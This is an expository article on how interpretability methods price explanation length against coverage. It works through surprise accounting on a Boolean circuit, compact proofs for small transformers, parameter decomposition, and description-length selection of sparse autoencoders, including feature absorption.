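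Kolmogorov complexity does not account for the computation a reader needs to get from a description to an explanation. A short program that contains the rules can simulate the grid and reproduce the correlation. The rules are therefore a complete and very short account, but a reader would need a great deal of computation to find the pattern behind the correlation from them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* acknowledges that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power and so describe human readers poorly. It points to *epiplexity*, a measure designed for observers with limited computing power, as a possible remedy.

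A long explanation is not necessarily hard to find. A pattern can produce a strong correlation only if it appears often, and it appears often only on a grid large enough for it to arise by chance. A search through random configurations that uses as much computation as the simulation should therefore find it. The same may hold for neural networks, in which case finding an explanation would take no more computation than training and running the model, but this is a conjecture.

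### What learning favours

Researchers often say that neural network training is biased towards simple solutions, but a solution that is simple in this sense may not have a short explanation. *Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, describes which solutions Bayesian learning favours. In Bayesian learning, every setting of the weights starts with some probability, which the data then raise or lower. Probability gathers where the model predicts well. Among regions that predict equally well, those where many nearby settings also do well have more probability.

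The theory measures this with the *learning coefficient*, κ. The volume of weight settings whose error is within ε of the best shrinks roughly like ε<sup>κ</sup>, so a weight with no effect on the error adds nothing to κ. Suppose a model has one weight, w, between −1 and 1. If its error is w², an error below one in a million requires w to be within 0.001 of zero, and specifying w that precisely takes about 10 bits. If the error is w⁴, w only has to be within 0.032 of zero, which takes about 5 bits. The coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, even though each model has one weight that affects the error.

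Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use this to extend the two-part message to neural networks. The classical theory assumes that different settings of the weights always give different predictions, which is false for networks. In their code, the sender gives a shorter name to a model that takes up more volume. For n data points, the message exceeds the ideal length by

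κ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where m is a whole number that depends on the shape of the region. With a billion data points, lowering κ by 1 saves about 30 bits. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights matches their source exactly.

They also tested the idea on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They compressed each model, for example by storing its weights less precisely, until its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated coefficients tended to tolerate less compression, and when the compression consisted of reducing precision, the relationship was linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large language model, so the experiment compares one estimate of complexity with another.

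Simplicity in this sense includes robustness. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) studies programs whose symbols a machine may misread while running them. If a program can correct such errors, small disturbances change its output less, which lowers the upper bound on its learning coefficient. In the simplest case, a symbol with two possible values contributes at most 1/2 to this bound. If the program still works after up to s misreadings of that symbol, the maximum falls to 1/(s + 2), or 1/4 for two misreadings. Bayesian learning can therefore favour an error-correcting program over another of the same length and accuracy.

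This kind of simplicity is still a length, but it is measured in a code that depends on the network's architecture and that people do not read. In that code, a program that does a calculation three times and takes a majority vote may count as simpler than one that does it once, even though a person has more to read. Bayesian learning is only an idealised model of ordinary training, so it is unsettled whether ordinary training also favours error correction. If it does, networks will tend to contain backup mechanisms. A length penalty favours explanations that omit these mechanisms, as it did with the network that copied its input into two internal values.

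## Scoring both in bits

Surprise accounting, which Jacob Hilton of ARC described in June 2024, does without the price λ. It measures both the explanation and what the explanation leaves out in bits, then adds the two:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The best explanation is the one with the lowest total. An event with probability p has a surprise of log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and ten heads in a row have 10. An explanation is more surprising the more it relies on facts about the network that could easily have been otherwise. For instance, relying on two weights having the same sign adds 1 bit, because two random weights have the same sign half the time.

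Calculating the second term requires a probability for the behaviour, even if the explanation is incomplete. ARC gets this from a *heuristic explanation*, a best estimate that assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, a person who knows of no pattern in the digits of π can treat them as random and estimate that a tenth are zeros. The estimate isn't proven and may change when someone points out more structure.

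A bit of explanation length counts the same as a bit of surprise in the behaviour, because probabilities multiply and so their bits add. Suppose the facts in an explanation had a 1 in 8 chance of holding and, given those facts, the behaviour has a 1 in 4 chance. The chance of both is 1 in 32, and the total surprise is 3 + 2 = 5 bits. An extra bit in either term halves the joint probability, so making an explanation one bit longer lowers the total if it removes more than one bit of surprise from the behaviour.

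This rate also corrects for searching. A researcher who checks 1,024 patterns should expect about ten to show a one-in-a-hundred coincidence by chance. Specifying one of the 1,024 patterns takes 10 bits, but a one-in-a-hundred coincidence saves only 6.6, so including it in the explanation raises the total.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate swaps TRUE and FALSE. The circuit's top and bottom halves both receive the same eight inputs, and each half uses seven AND and OR gates to combine them into four values, then two, then one. A final gate combines the results of the two halves. The gates look randomly chosen, but the output is TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

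With no explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, so it carries one bit of surprise. The empty explanation itself adds zero bits, so 256 outputs of TRUE have a total surprise of 256 bits.

The first explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, because an AND was equally likely. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE now has a surprise of log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 256 × 0.415, or about 107.25 bits.

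The next explanation adds the pattern of NOT gates. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate on it. In later layers, either both wires have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, including the two wires into the final gate, so specifying the pattern takes 15 bits.

The NOT gates make the two halves tend to disagree. In the first layer, the paired wires always carry opposite values, so their correlation is −1. If they then enter an AND gate in one half and an OR gate in the other, the outputs are opposite too. If they enter two gates of the same kind, the correlation is zero, averaging over both kinds. The explanation does not yet specify which gates are AND and which are OR, so the two cases are equally likely under it, and the correlation weakens to −0.5. After the second layer of gates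 it is −0.25, and after the third −0.125.

The final OR gate outputs FALSE only if both halves are FALSE. If the halves were independent, this would happen a quarter of the time. The correlation of −0.125 reduces that by an eighth, to 0.21875, so the probability of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125. Each output now has a surprise of about 0.356 bits, and the total is 16 + 256 × 0.356, or about 107.17 bits.

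Describing the NOT gates takes 15 bits and reduces the remaining surprise by 15.08 bits, from 106.25 to 91.17, a net improvement of only 0.08 bits. The pattern of NOT gates has no exceptions, but little of its effect reaches the output while the AND and OR gates are still unexplained.

The last explanation adds that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this takes 7 bits to state. By De Morgan's law, NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b). Every pair of wires therefore carries opposite values, and the bottom half's output is the negation of the top half's. One half must output TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. The explanation is 23 bits long and leaves no surprise.

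| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left in the outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| OR gate and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last 7 bits remove 91 bits of surprise, but only because the NOT pattern is already included. Someone who added one pattern at a time and stopped when the gains became negligible would stop at 107 bits. ARC proposed finding explanations automatically by gradually adjusting their parameters to lower the total, and such a search could stall at a step like the third.

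These scores depend on what else the circuit might have been. The OR gate takes 1 bit to specify if AND and OR were equally likely, but it would take 2 bits if four kinds of gate were equally likely. Choosing this set of alternatives, called the *reference class*, raises the same difficulty as choosing a language for measuring description length.

A two-part message about the 256 outputs could begin "all TRUE", which takes only a few bits but fits any circuit that always outputs TRUE, whatever its gates. Under surprise accounting, an explanation has to give a reason why this particular circuit does so. An explanation that just checks every output has 256 bits of surprise, 1 for each TRUE.

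### When to stop looking

Hilton's test helps a researcher who has found a 23-bit explanation judge whether to look for a shorter one. It compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, also measured in bits. For example, choosing the best of 1,024 random circuits is 10 bits of optimisation. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

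Hilton could apply the test because he had built the circuit himself. He randomly chose the seven gates in the top half and which of their 14 inputs had a NOT gate. He then made the bottom half the negation of the top half and joined the two with an OR gate. His non-random choices were the bottom half's seven gates and 14 NOT positions, the type of the final gate, and the matching of the two wires into it. That makes 23 choices, the same number as the total surprise.

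The test also helps decide when a lookup table is good enough. For the circuit, a table of outputs is a poor explanation because its total is 256 bits, all from the length of the table, which leaves nothing unexplained. But suppose someone tosses a coin for each of 1,000 names and trains a network to reproduce the results. The table takes 1,000 bits. Training also had to supply about 1,000 bits of optimisation, because random guesses would all be right only once in 2<sup>1000</sup> attempts. The table is good enough because its length matches the optimisation it explains. If the right answer instead depended on whether a name had an even number of letters, and the network had learned to count letters, an explanation of how it counts would probably have a much lower total than the table.

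ARC has kept to this view of random facts. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, someone at ARC wrote that a function chosen at random has no explanation shorter than its list of values. By contrast, a single belief about gravity can explain many separate facts about falling fruit.

Researchers seldom know how much optimisation went into a trained network's behaviour. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, uses the number of bits in the weights as an upper bound on this. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise of its explanation is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

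The smallest network ARC describes in detail has 10 weights. It receives two numbers and has to point to the smaller one, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 attempts. ARC began by rescaling the network into an equivalent form, which added no surprise because this works whatever the weights are. The rest of the explanation added up as follows:

- ARC checked the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of four weights was larger or smaller than 1 in size, for 14 bits.
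- It followed that the possible inputs divide into regions. In each region the network multiplies the two numbers by two fixed coefficients and compares the results. ARC checked which coefficient was larger in four of these regions, for 4 bits.
- In two other regions the coefficients had to be almost equal. They agreed to within one part in 2,048, which is worth 11 bits per region, or 22 in all.

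The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the explanation predicts the error rate very closely. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two regions nearly equal. The upper bound is much looser, at 320 bits if the network stores each weight in 32 bits. That bound alone could not rule out a lot of undiscovered structure or show that 40 bits is enough.

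The method becomes much harder to apply as networks grow. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights, though it is less sure of this one. For a network with 432 weights, it worked out what several neurons compute but could not turn this into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Checking every region would not help, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. ARC now concentrates on a different standard: whether an estimate based on the weights is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation.

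The stopping test also assumes that a very surprising behaviour has a reason that someone could find. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this assumption into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit takes in and returns 3n bits. If n is 10, a random circuit should have about a thousand inputs where both the input and its output end in ten zeros. A circuit with no such inputs would be an enormous coincidence. According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking procedure that accepts some fairly short piece of advice about any circuit with no such inputs, but accepts no advice about 99% of random circuits.

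Even if the conjecture is true, researchers still have to find a reason and use it. In a 2026 overview of the research, an ARC researcher writes that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate.

### Information criteria

ARC compares total surprise to the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, a formula that statisticians use to choose between models of a set of data. The textbook chapter *Information Criteria* gives it as

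BIC = −2 LL<sub>max</sub> + P ln N,

where LL<sub>max</sub> is the logarithm of the highest probability that the model can give the data, P is the number of adjustable parameters and N is the number of data points. Lower is better. Dividing by 2 ln 2 converts the formula to bits:

log<sub>2</sub>(1/p<sub>max</sub>) + (P/2) log<sub>2</sub> N

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the data given the model, and the second is the number needed to encode the parameters. N data points typically determine a parameter to a precision of about 1/√N, and stating it that precisely takes ½ log<sub>2</sub> N bits. Each parameter therefore takes 4 bits with 256 data points and about 10 with a million.

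The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces P ln N with 2P. In the same units, the penalty is 1.44 bits per parameter, however many data points there are. AIC is designed for accurate prediction rather than short description, so expressing both terms in bits does not by itself determine how large the penalty per parameter should be. Surprise accounting weights bits in the two terms equally because it treats their total as the improbability of the explanation and the behaviour together.

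Philosophers of science have asked whether such criteria suit mechanistic models, which describe a system's parts and how they interact. *Are the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) and the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC)* (2024) concludes that simplicity matters for these models and that AIC and BIC apply to some of their submodels. However, it finds the criteria of little help for comparing full mechanistic models and calls for a fundamentally different approach.

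Surprise accounting avoids part of this problem because it can count structural claims, such as the claim that two gates match, as well as adjustable numbers. But the bits are easy to count in the circuit only because every gate and wire comes from a short list of possibilities. There is no such list of the mechanisms a trained network might contain, so a researcher has to supply one.

The list must not depend on what the researcher has already found. Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, argue that AIC and BIC are reliable only if there is a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each model. Otherwise, someone could fit a cubic curve with four adjustable parameters, then propose a "model" with the four fitted values built in. It would fit just as well and incur no penalty, because it has no adjustable parameters. Similarly,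 someone who had seen Hilton's circuit could choose a reference class in which the bottom half always negates the top half and the final gate is always an OR. All 23 bits would disappear, but nobody would understand the circuit any better.

### How many cases to count

Suppose a researcher tests the same circuit on only 16 of its 256 inputs, and it outputs TRUE every time. The OR-gate explanation now totals 1 + 16 × 0.415, or about 7.6 bits. The full explanation is as true as before, but it still takes 23 bits, so it scores worse than no explanation.

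| Explanation | Total for 16 inputs | Total for 60 inputs | Total for 256 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 60 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 7.6 | 25.9 | 107.25 |
| OR gate and NOT pattern | 21.7 | 37.4 | 107.17 |
| All gates | 23 | 23 | 23 |

The OR gate alone has the lowest total for up to 53 inputs, and the full explanation has the lowest for 54 or more. Adding the NOT pattern to the OR gate lowers the total only with at least 255 inputs, so its tiny advantage in Hilton's example would disappear if he had used 254 inputs instead of 256.

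The number of inputs does the job of λ. If F is the share of the original surprise that an explanation removes, L is its own surprise and N is the number of yes-or-no outputs, the total is L + N(1 − F). The explanation with the lowest total is therefore the one with the highest F − L/N. This is the earlier score with λ equal to 1/N, or 1/256 for the whole circuit and 1/16 for the small test. A researcher who doubles the number of inputs halves the price of length. (There are other ways to set that price.)

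The stopping test also fails when there are too few inputs. The builder put 23 bits of optimisation into the circuit, but sixteen TRUE outputs have only 16 bits of surprise without any explanation. Because 16 is less than 23, an empty explanation would pass the test and count as full understanding.

Eight true-or-false inputs give a natural number of cases to count, but a language model's prompts do not. If a researcher counted all 10<sup>47</sup> or so ten-word prompts, the penalty for length would be negligible, and a minute improvement could justify an explanation trillions of bits long. If the researcher counted a sample of a million prompts and recorded one yes-or-no answer for each, no explanation longer than a million bits could save as many bits as it used.

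The cases also need weights. Suppose each of the circuit's 256 inputs carries 1 bit of surprise, and a 10-bit explanation removes all of it from 16 of them. If every input counts equally, the explanation saves 16 bits, which is more than its length, so it is worth having. If the researcher instead weights inputs by how often they occur in use, keeping the total weight at 256, the saving depends on how common those 16 are. It is 128 bits if they make up half of all use, but only 2.56 bits if they make up 1%, which is less than the explanation's length. Weighting by frequency suits an account of typical behaviour, but it means that leaving out rare exceptions adds few bits to the total.

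The researcher must also choose which behaviour to explain. If the question is only why the circuit outputs TRUE on at least half of its inputs, there is little to explain, because 256 coin tosses would give at least half heads about 52% of the time. That is 0.93 bits of surprise, fewer bits than it takes to point out the OR gate. If the behaviour is a single number, such as average loss, the researcher must also decide how closely an explanation has to match it.

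In the circuit example, Hilton already knew that every output was TRUE. In safety work, a researcher usually knows only that nothing bad happened in a sample of inputs, and wants to know about the rest. One approach is to find the explanation with the lowest total for the sample and see what it implies for the other inputs. With 60 inputs tested, the full explanation of the circuit has the lowest total, and it correctly implies that the other 196 outputs are TRUE. With 16 tested, the OR gate has the lowest total, and it leads to an estimate that a quarter of the untested outputs are FALSE.

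## Setting the price of length

Unlike surprise accounting, most methods measure coverage and length in different units, so a researcher has to choose how to trade one against the other. One way is to subtract a fixed penalty λ per unit of length from coverage and take the explanation with the highest score. Another is to fix a maximum length and take the explanation that covers the most within it. A third is to fix a minimum coverage and take the shortest explanation that reaches it.

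### A price, a budget or a target

Suppose a researcher has four explanations of the same behaviour and scores each as the percentage explained minus λ times the number of bits. (λ is now in percentage points per bit.)

| Explanation | Score at λ = 0.003 | Score at λ = 0.001 | Score at λ = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits, 80% | 77 | 79 | 79.8 |
| 5,000 bits, 90% | 75 | 85 | 89 |
| 12,000 bits, 91% | 55 | 79 | 88.6 |
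| 20,000 bits, 95% | 35 | 75 | 91 |

With a penalty of 0.003 points per bit, the 1,000-bit explanation scores highest. At 0.001 the 5,000-bit explanation does, and at 0.0002 the 20,000-bit one does. The 5,000-bit explanation overtakes the 1,000-bit one when the penalty falls below 0.0025, because its extra 4,000 bits add 10 points to the share of behaviour explained. The 20,000-bit explanation takes the lead below about 0.00033, because another 15,000 bits add 5 points.

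The 12,000-bit explanation is not the best choice at any λ. It covers one point more than the 5,000-bit explanation but is 7,000 bits longer, so it scores higher only if λ is below about 0.00014 points per bit. At any such λ, the 20,000-bit explanation scores higher still, because it adds another four points for 8,000 more bits. On a chart of coverage against length, the 12,000-bit explanation lies below the straight line from the 5,000-bit explanation to the 20,000-bit one, which passes through 92.3% at 12,000 bits.

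A budget of 12,000 bits does select this explanation, and so does a target of 91%. Any explanation that scores highest at some penalty per bit is also selected by a budget equal to its length, because an explanation of the same length or less that covered more would have scored higher.

Whether to choose the 12,000-bit explanation depends on why length matters. If each bit takes about the same time to read, it is poor value. If the reader has one day and can get through only 12,000 bits, the 20,000-bit explanation is too long, even though it is better value. A coverage target suits an auditor who has to meet a standard, but it ignores how much length is needed to reach it. Raising the target from 90% to 90.1% makes the explanation 7,000 bits longer. Length budgets cause similar jumps, since cutting a budget of 5,000 bits by one bit lowers the coverage from 90% to 80%.

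### Proof length against proved accuracy

A researcher can also put off choosing a price for length and plot the whole trade-off. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), the work on proofs that ARC discusses, does this for 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head, which sets how much each of the four numbers influences the output. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies whatever it gives weight to. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

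The team turned this account into 102 proof strategies, each a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on a model's accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, because a record of those operations makes up nearly all of the proof.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2<sup>47</sup>, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
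| Check only simplified inputs | 2<sup>25</sup>, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2<sup>21</sup>, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The 34-million-operation proof relies on a theorem that, for this type of transformer, a model that is right on every simplified version of an input is also right on the original. A simplified version contains at most three different numbers, which are the input's largest, its last and one other. The proof counts the original as wrong if the model fails on any simplified version, even though the model may get the original right, and this lowers the accuracy it can prove by almost five percentage points. The 2-million-operation proof saves more work by grouping the numbers well below the largest and assuming that they do as much harm as any of them could. A proof has to assume the worst values for whatever an explanation leaves out,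 whereas causal scrubbing would use random ones.

Of these three proofs, the one with 34 million operations scores highest from a length penalty λ just below 0.8 percentage points per million operations down to one more than 20 million times smaller. In the example with four explanations, the 5,000-bit one scores highest over only a 7.5-fold range of λ. When the curve bends as sharply as it does for the three proofs, a rough guess at λ is good enough.

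Better understanding can also improve the trade-off between a proof's length and what it guarantees. One trick separates the average effect of a number from the variation around it. Without it, the 2-million-operation proof guarantees only 34.9%, at about the same length. Proofs of the same type also gave tighter bounds for models whose attention came closer to depending on size alone, as the explanation claims.

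The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices (tables of weights). Approximating the product as a whole leaves little error. If a proof approximates each matrix separately and assumes the errors combine in the worst way, the bound on the error becomes orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guarantees nothing useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors stay small. Larger networks have many more places for errors to combine, so they may have no short proof with a tight bound.

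### Splitting the weights into parts

Other methods build the trade-off into the search for an explanation. Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of components, in the hope that each component is one mechanism and that any given input needs only a few. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version in January 2025, with three losses that training reduces together:

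L<sub>faithfulness</sub> = MSE(θ\*, Σ<sub>c</sub> P<sub>c</sub>)

L<sub>minimality</sub> = D(f(x, θ\*), f(x, κ(x)))

L<sub>simplicity</sub> = Σ<sub>c</sub> s<sub>c</sub>(x) Σ<sub>l,m</sub> |σ<sub>c,l,m</sub>|<sup>p</sup>

The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the network's weights, θ\*, and the sum of the components P<sub>c</sub>. For the minimality loss, the method sums the k components that most influence the output on input x to get κ(x). D measures how far the output with weights κ(x) is from the output with weights θ\*.

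The simplicity loss applies only to the chosen components, for which s<sub>c</sub>(x) is 1 rather than 0. The numbers σ are the component's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each independent direction in each layer l. Because p is between 0 and 1, a component has a lower loss if it acts along few directions in few layers. The method combines two of the rules, because k sets a limit and the weights that multiply the losses set how much each one counts.

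Braun and colleagues tried this on toy networks. Two of them compress their inputs and then reconstruct them, one reducing 5 inputs to 2 internal values and the other 40 to 10. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with similarities of 0.998 and 0.996 out of 1. But they were only 89% and 94% of the correct size, so the explanation included the mechanisms but understated their strength. The team suspects that the simplicity loss shrank the components as it competed with the minimality loss. A penalty can shrink a single number in the same way. If the true value is 1 and a method minimises (1 − z)² + λz, the best z is 1 − λ/2, so a λ of 0.2 gives 0.9.

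A third toy network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, but the results depended heavily on k. When k allowed more components than an input needed, the method spread one computation over several components. When the team split the network's neurons over two layers, more components mixed two functions.

The first successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025), dropped the fixed k and divided each weight matrix into *subcomponents*, each of which acts along a single direction. A small extra network predicts how important each subcomponent is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then removes the less important ones by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. A penalty with weight β<sub>3</sub> keeps the predicted importances low. On the same two compression networks,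 the subcomponents were 99% and 101% of the correct size.

The weight of the new penalty, β<sub>3</sub>, still had to be chosen carefully. In the network with 100 functions, a β<sub>3</sub> that was too low left many subcomponents active for a single input. When it was too high, the importances shrank, the outputs no longer matched the original network's, and the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output, which is one large mechanism, broke into roughly 100 pieces. At a moderate β<sub>3</sub>, the method found 50 subcomponents in that matrix that always act together and so form a single mechanism. The January method had split the same matrix into 100 components, about one for each function, which Bushnaq and colleagues blame on a badly chosen k. They had not known beforehand which answer was right. A poor setting can therefore give the wrong number of mechanisms as well as an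 explanation of the wrong length.

They also describe an ideal case in which any β<sub>3</sub> above zero would work. If unused mechanisms had no effect on the output, and there were no noise or rounding, leaving them out would not reduce the share of behaviour explained, so the smallest penalty would be enough. In practice unused mechanisms have small effects, and β<sub>3</sub> determines which of them count as part of the explanation.

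### A decomposition of a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied parameter decomposition to small transformers. In April 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, applied a new version to a whole language model with 67 million weights. The new version has five losses. Two, with coefficients of 0.5 each, keep the outputs the same when supposedly unused subcomponents are missing. A third, with a coefficient of 0.0002, limits how many subcomponents are needed for each input, and a fourth, with a coefficient of 0.0001, penalises subcomponents that are needed for many inputs. The last, with a coefficient of 10 million, makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights. The losses are on very different scales, so their relative importance can't be judged from the coefficients.

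The penalty on frequent use is meant to discourage one subcomponent from combining two unrelated mechanisms. It grows slightly faster than the number of uses, roughly as s log<sub>2</sub>(1 + s) for s uses. A subcomponent with 1,000 uses adds about 9,970, while two with 500 uses each add a total of about 8,970, so splitting the combined one lowers the penalty.

One of the two output losses uses a search for the most harmful way to remove supposedly unused subcomponents. Without such a test, the decomposition could be a lookup table with a separate component for every training input. The test rules this out because those components would interfere with one another if several were present at once. But Bushnaq and colleagues do not want the decomposition to preserve the output under every possible removal. Many unused mechanisms have tiny effects, and a search can find the combination in which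 these add up, so the decomposition would have to include nearly everything.

The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents in total and an average of 205 at each position in a text. The last column below gives the share of the original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents present | Loss | Share of training matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
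| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with importance above 0 recovers 97% of the loss when the baseline is random guessing (a loss of about 10.83), but only 12% when measured by the share of training matched. A longer explanation can therefore gain at most 3 percentage points under the first measure and 88 under the second. The same length penalty λ may stop the search under one measure but not the other, so the researcher has to choose a measure before setting λ.

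The explanation is also fragile. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful removal, the outputs differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. After 320 steps they differed by 40.2, so removing only subcomponents the method had labelled unimportant could severely distort the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think a much more robust decomposition is possible.

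They set the penalty weights largely by trial. In their guide for other researchers, they warn that too high a weight on the number of subcomponents makes the decomposition collapse and match the outputs poorly, while too low a weight leaves too many subcomponents active. They say they have no principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

A further price, α, comes in when they group subcomponents that work together. Each use of a group takes log<sub>2</sub>(k) bits to name it among k groups, plus α for every subcomponent in it. Two equally common subcomponents belong together if

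α < c/(1 − c) × log<sub>2</sub>(k)/2,

where c is how often one is in use when the other is. With 10,000 groups, an α of 10 merges two subcomponents that coincide 90% of the time but not two that coincide half the time. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, because most subcomponents already made sense on their own.

One proposal for future versions is to replace the single fixed length penalty with a prediction, for each subcomponent, of the penalty at which it drops out of the explanation. A reader could then choose anything from a short, rough account to a long, accurate one without running a new decomposition. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) instead saves effort by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data.

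### Choosing a sparse autoencoder by description length

Sparse autoencoders use a dictionary of features to describe a network's internal values rather than its weights. To choose between autoencoders, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, set the largest acceptable error, ε, and train several that stay within it. They then store the feature values as coarsely as ε allows and pick the autoencoder with the shortest description.

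If L<sub>0</sub> features out of D are active and each value takes B bits, the description takes at most about

L<sub>0</sub> × (B + log<sub>2</sub> D)

bits, because the sender has to say which features are active and how strongly. An existing autoencoder for GPT-2 has 65 active features out of 25,000. With 7 bits per value, that comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 internal values directly takes 5,376 bits.

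At the other extreme, the dictionary has an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, and each text activates only one feature. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this, but they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. Naming the entry takes 1,999 bits and its value takes 7, so the total should be 2,006. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, and it holds the options to different standards of accuracy, since the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance while the other two are meant to be exact.

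A test on images of handwritten digits held the error fixed. Autoencoders with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and those with very few learned something close to whole digits. The shortest description came from between these extremes, where the features looked like pen strokes and could appear in several digits. This is encouraging because strokes are a natural way to describe handwriting, but the test used only one simple dataset.

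Penalising description length can also favour the opposite choice from penalising the number of active features. Suppose two properties, A and B, each occur in 10% of cases. An autoencoder can learn a feature for each, or it can learn three features: A alone, B alone, and both together. The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, because it uses one feature instead of two when A and B occur together. If A and B are independent, the two features take 0.94 bits per case and the three take 0.95. If A and B occur together in 8% of cases, the two features still take 0.94 bits but the three take only 0.69. A separate feature for the combination therefore shortens the description only if the combination is common enough.

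### When the penalty distorts the features

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder to minimise its squared error plus λ times a measure of how many features are active. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes a side effect called *feature absorption*. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may be active on 95% of words that start with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

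Suppose the autoencoder has a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". The straightforward description of "snake" uses both features. But the "snake" feature can also carry the information that the word starts with S, so the general feature can stay inactive. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty is lower because one feature is active instead of two. The general feature now means "starts with S, except for snake".

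In this idealised case, any λ above zero favours absorption, because the error is the same with or without the distortion. Lowering λ therefore doesn't prevent absorption unless λ reaches zero, which removes the pressure to use few features at all. This differs from the ideal case for parameter decomposition, where any positive penalty would lead to the right mechanisms.

A researcher who looks only at error and sparsity will not notice absorption, because it improves sparsity without changing error. The usual test trains a simple classifier to read a word's first letter from the network's internal values, then looks for words that the classifier gets right but for which the main feature for that letter is inactive. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), early versions of the test removed features to find which one had taken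 over, while newer ones directly measure how much each feature contributes to the classifier's answer.

A related distortion is that a general feature can split into more specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. Things that often occur together can also merge into one feature. If the penalty applies to the size of the feature values, it makes them too small, as *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. The same shrinkage affected the first parameter decomposition.

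Replacing sparsity with description length does not automatically cure absorption. Suppose 40% of texts mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird.

| Features | Active on average | Bits per text |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", sent separately | 0.6 | 1.69 |
| "Bird" and "animal other than a bird" | 0.4 | 1.44 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if there is an animal | 0.6 | 1.37 |

If the code sends every feature separately, the absorbed version is shorter than the one that keeps "animal" intact. The intact version is shorter only if the code can leave out whether "bird" is active when "animal" is not. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this hierarchical code is always shorter than the absorbed version. Counting active features would still favour absorption.

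One proposal is to use autoencoders that arrange features in trees, so that a specific feature can be active only if its general one is. *Tree SAE* (2026) develops an autoencoder that learns such hierarchies. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead disrupts patterns of word co-occurrence in the training text. This consistently reduced absorption in two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and improved results on other tests.

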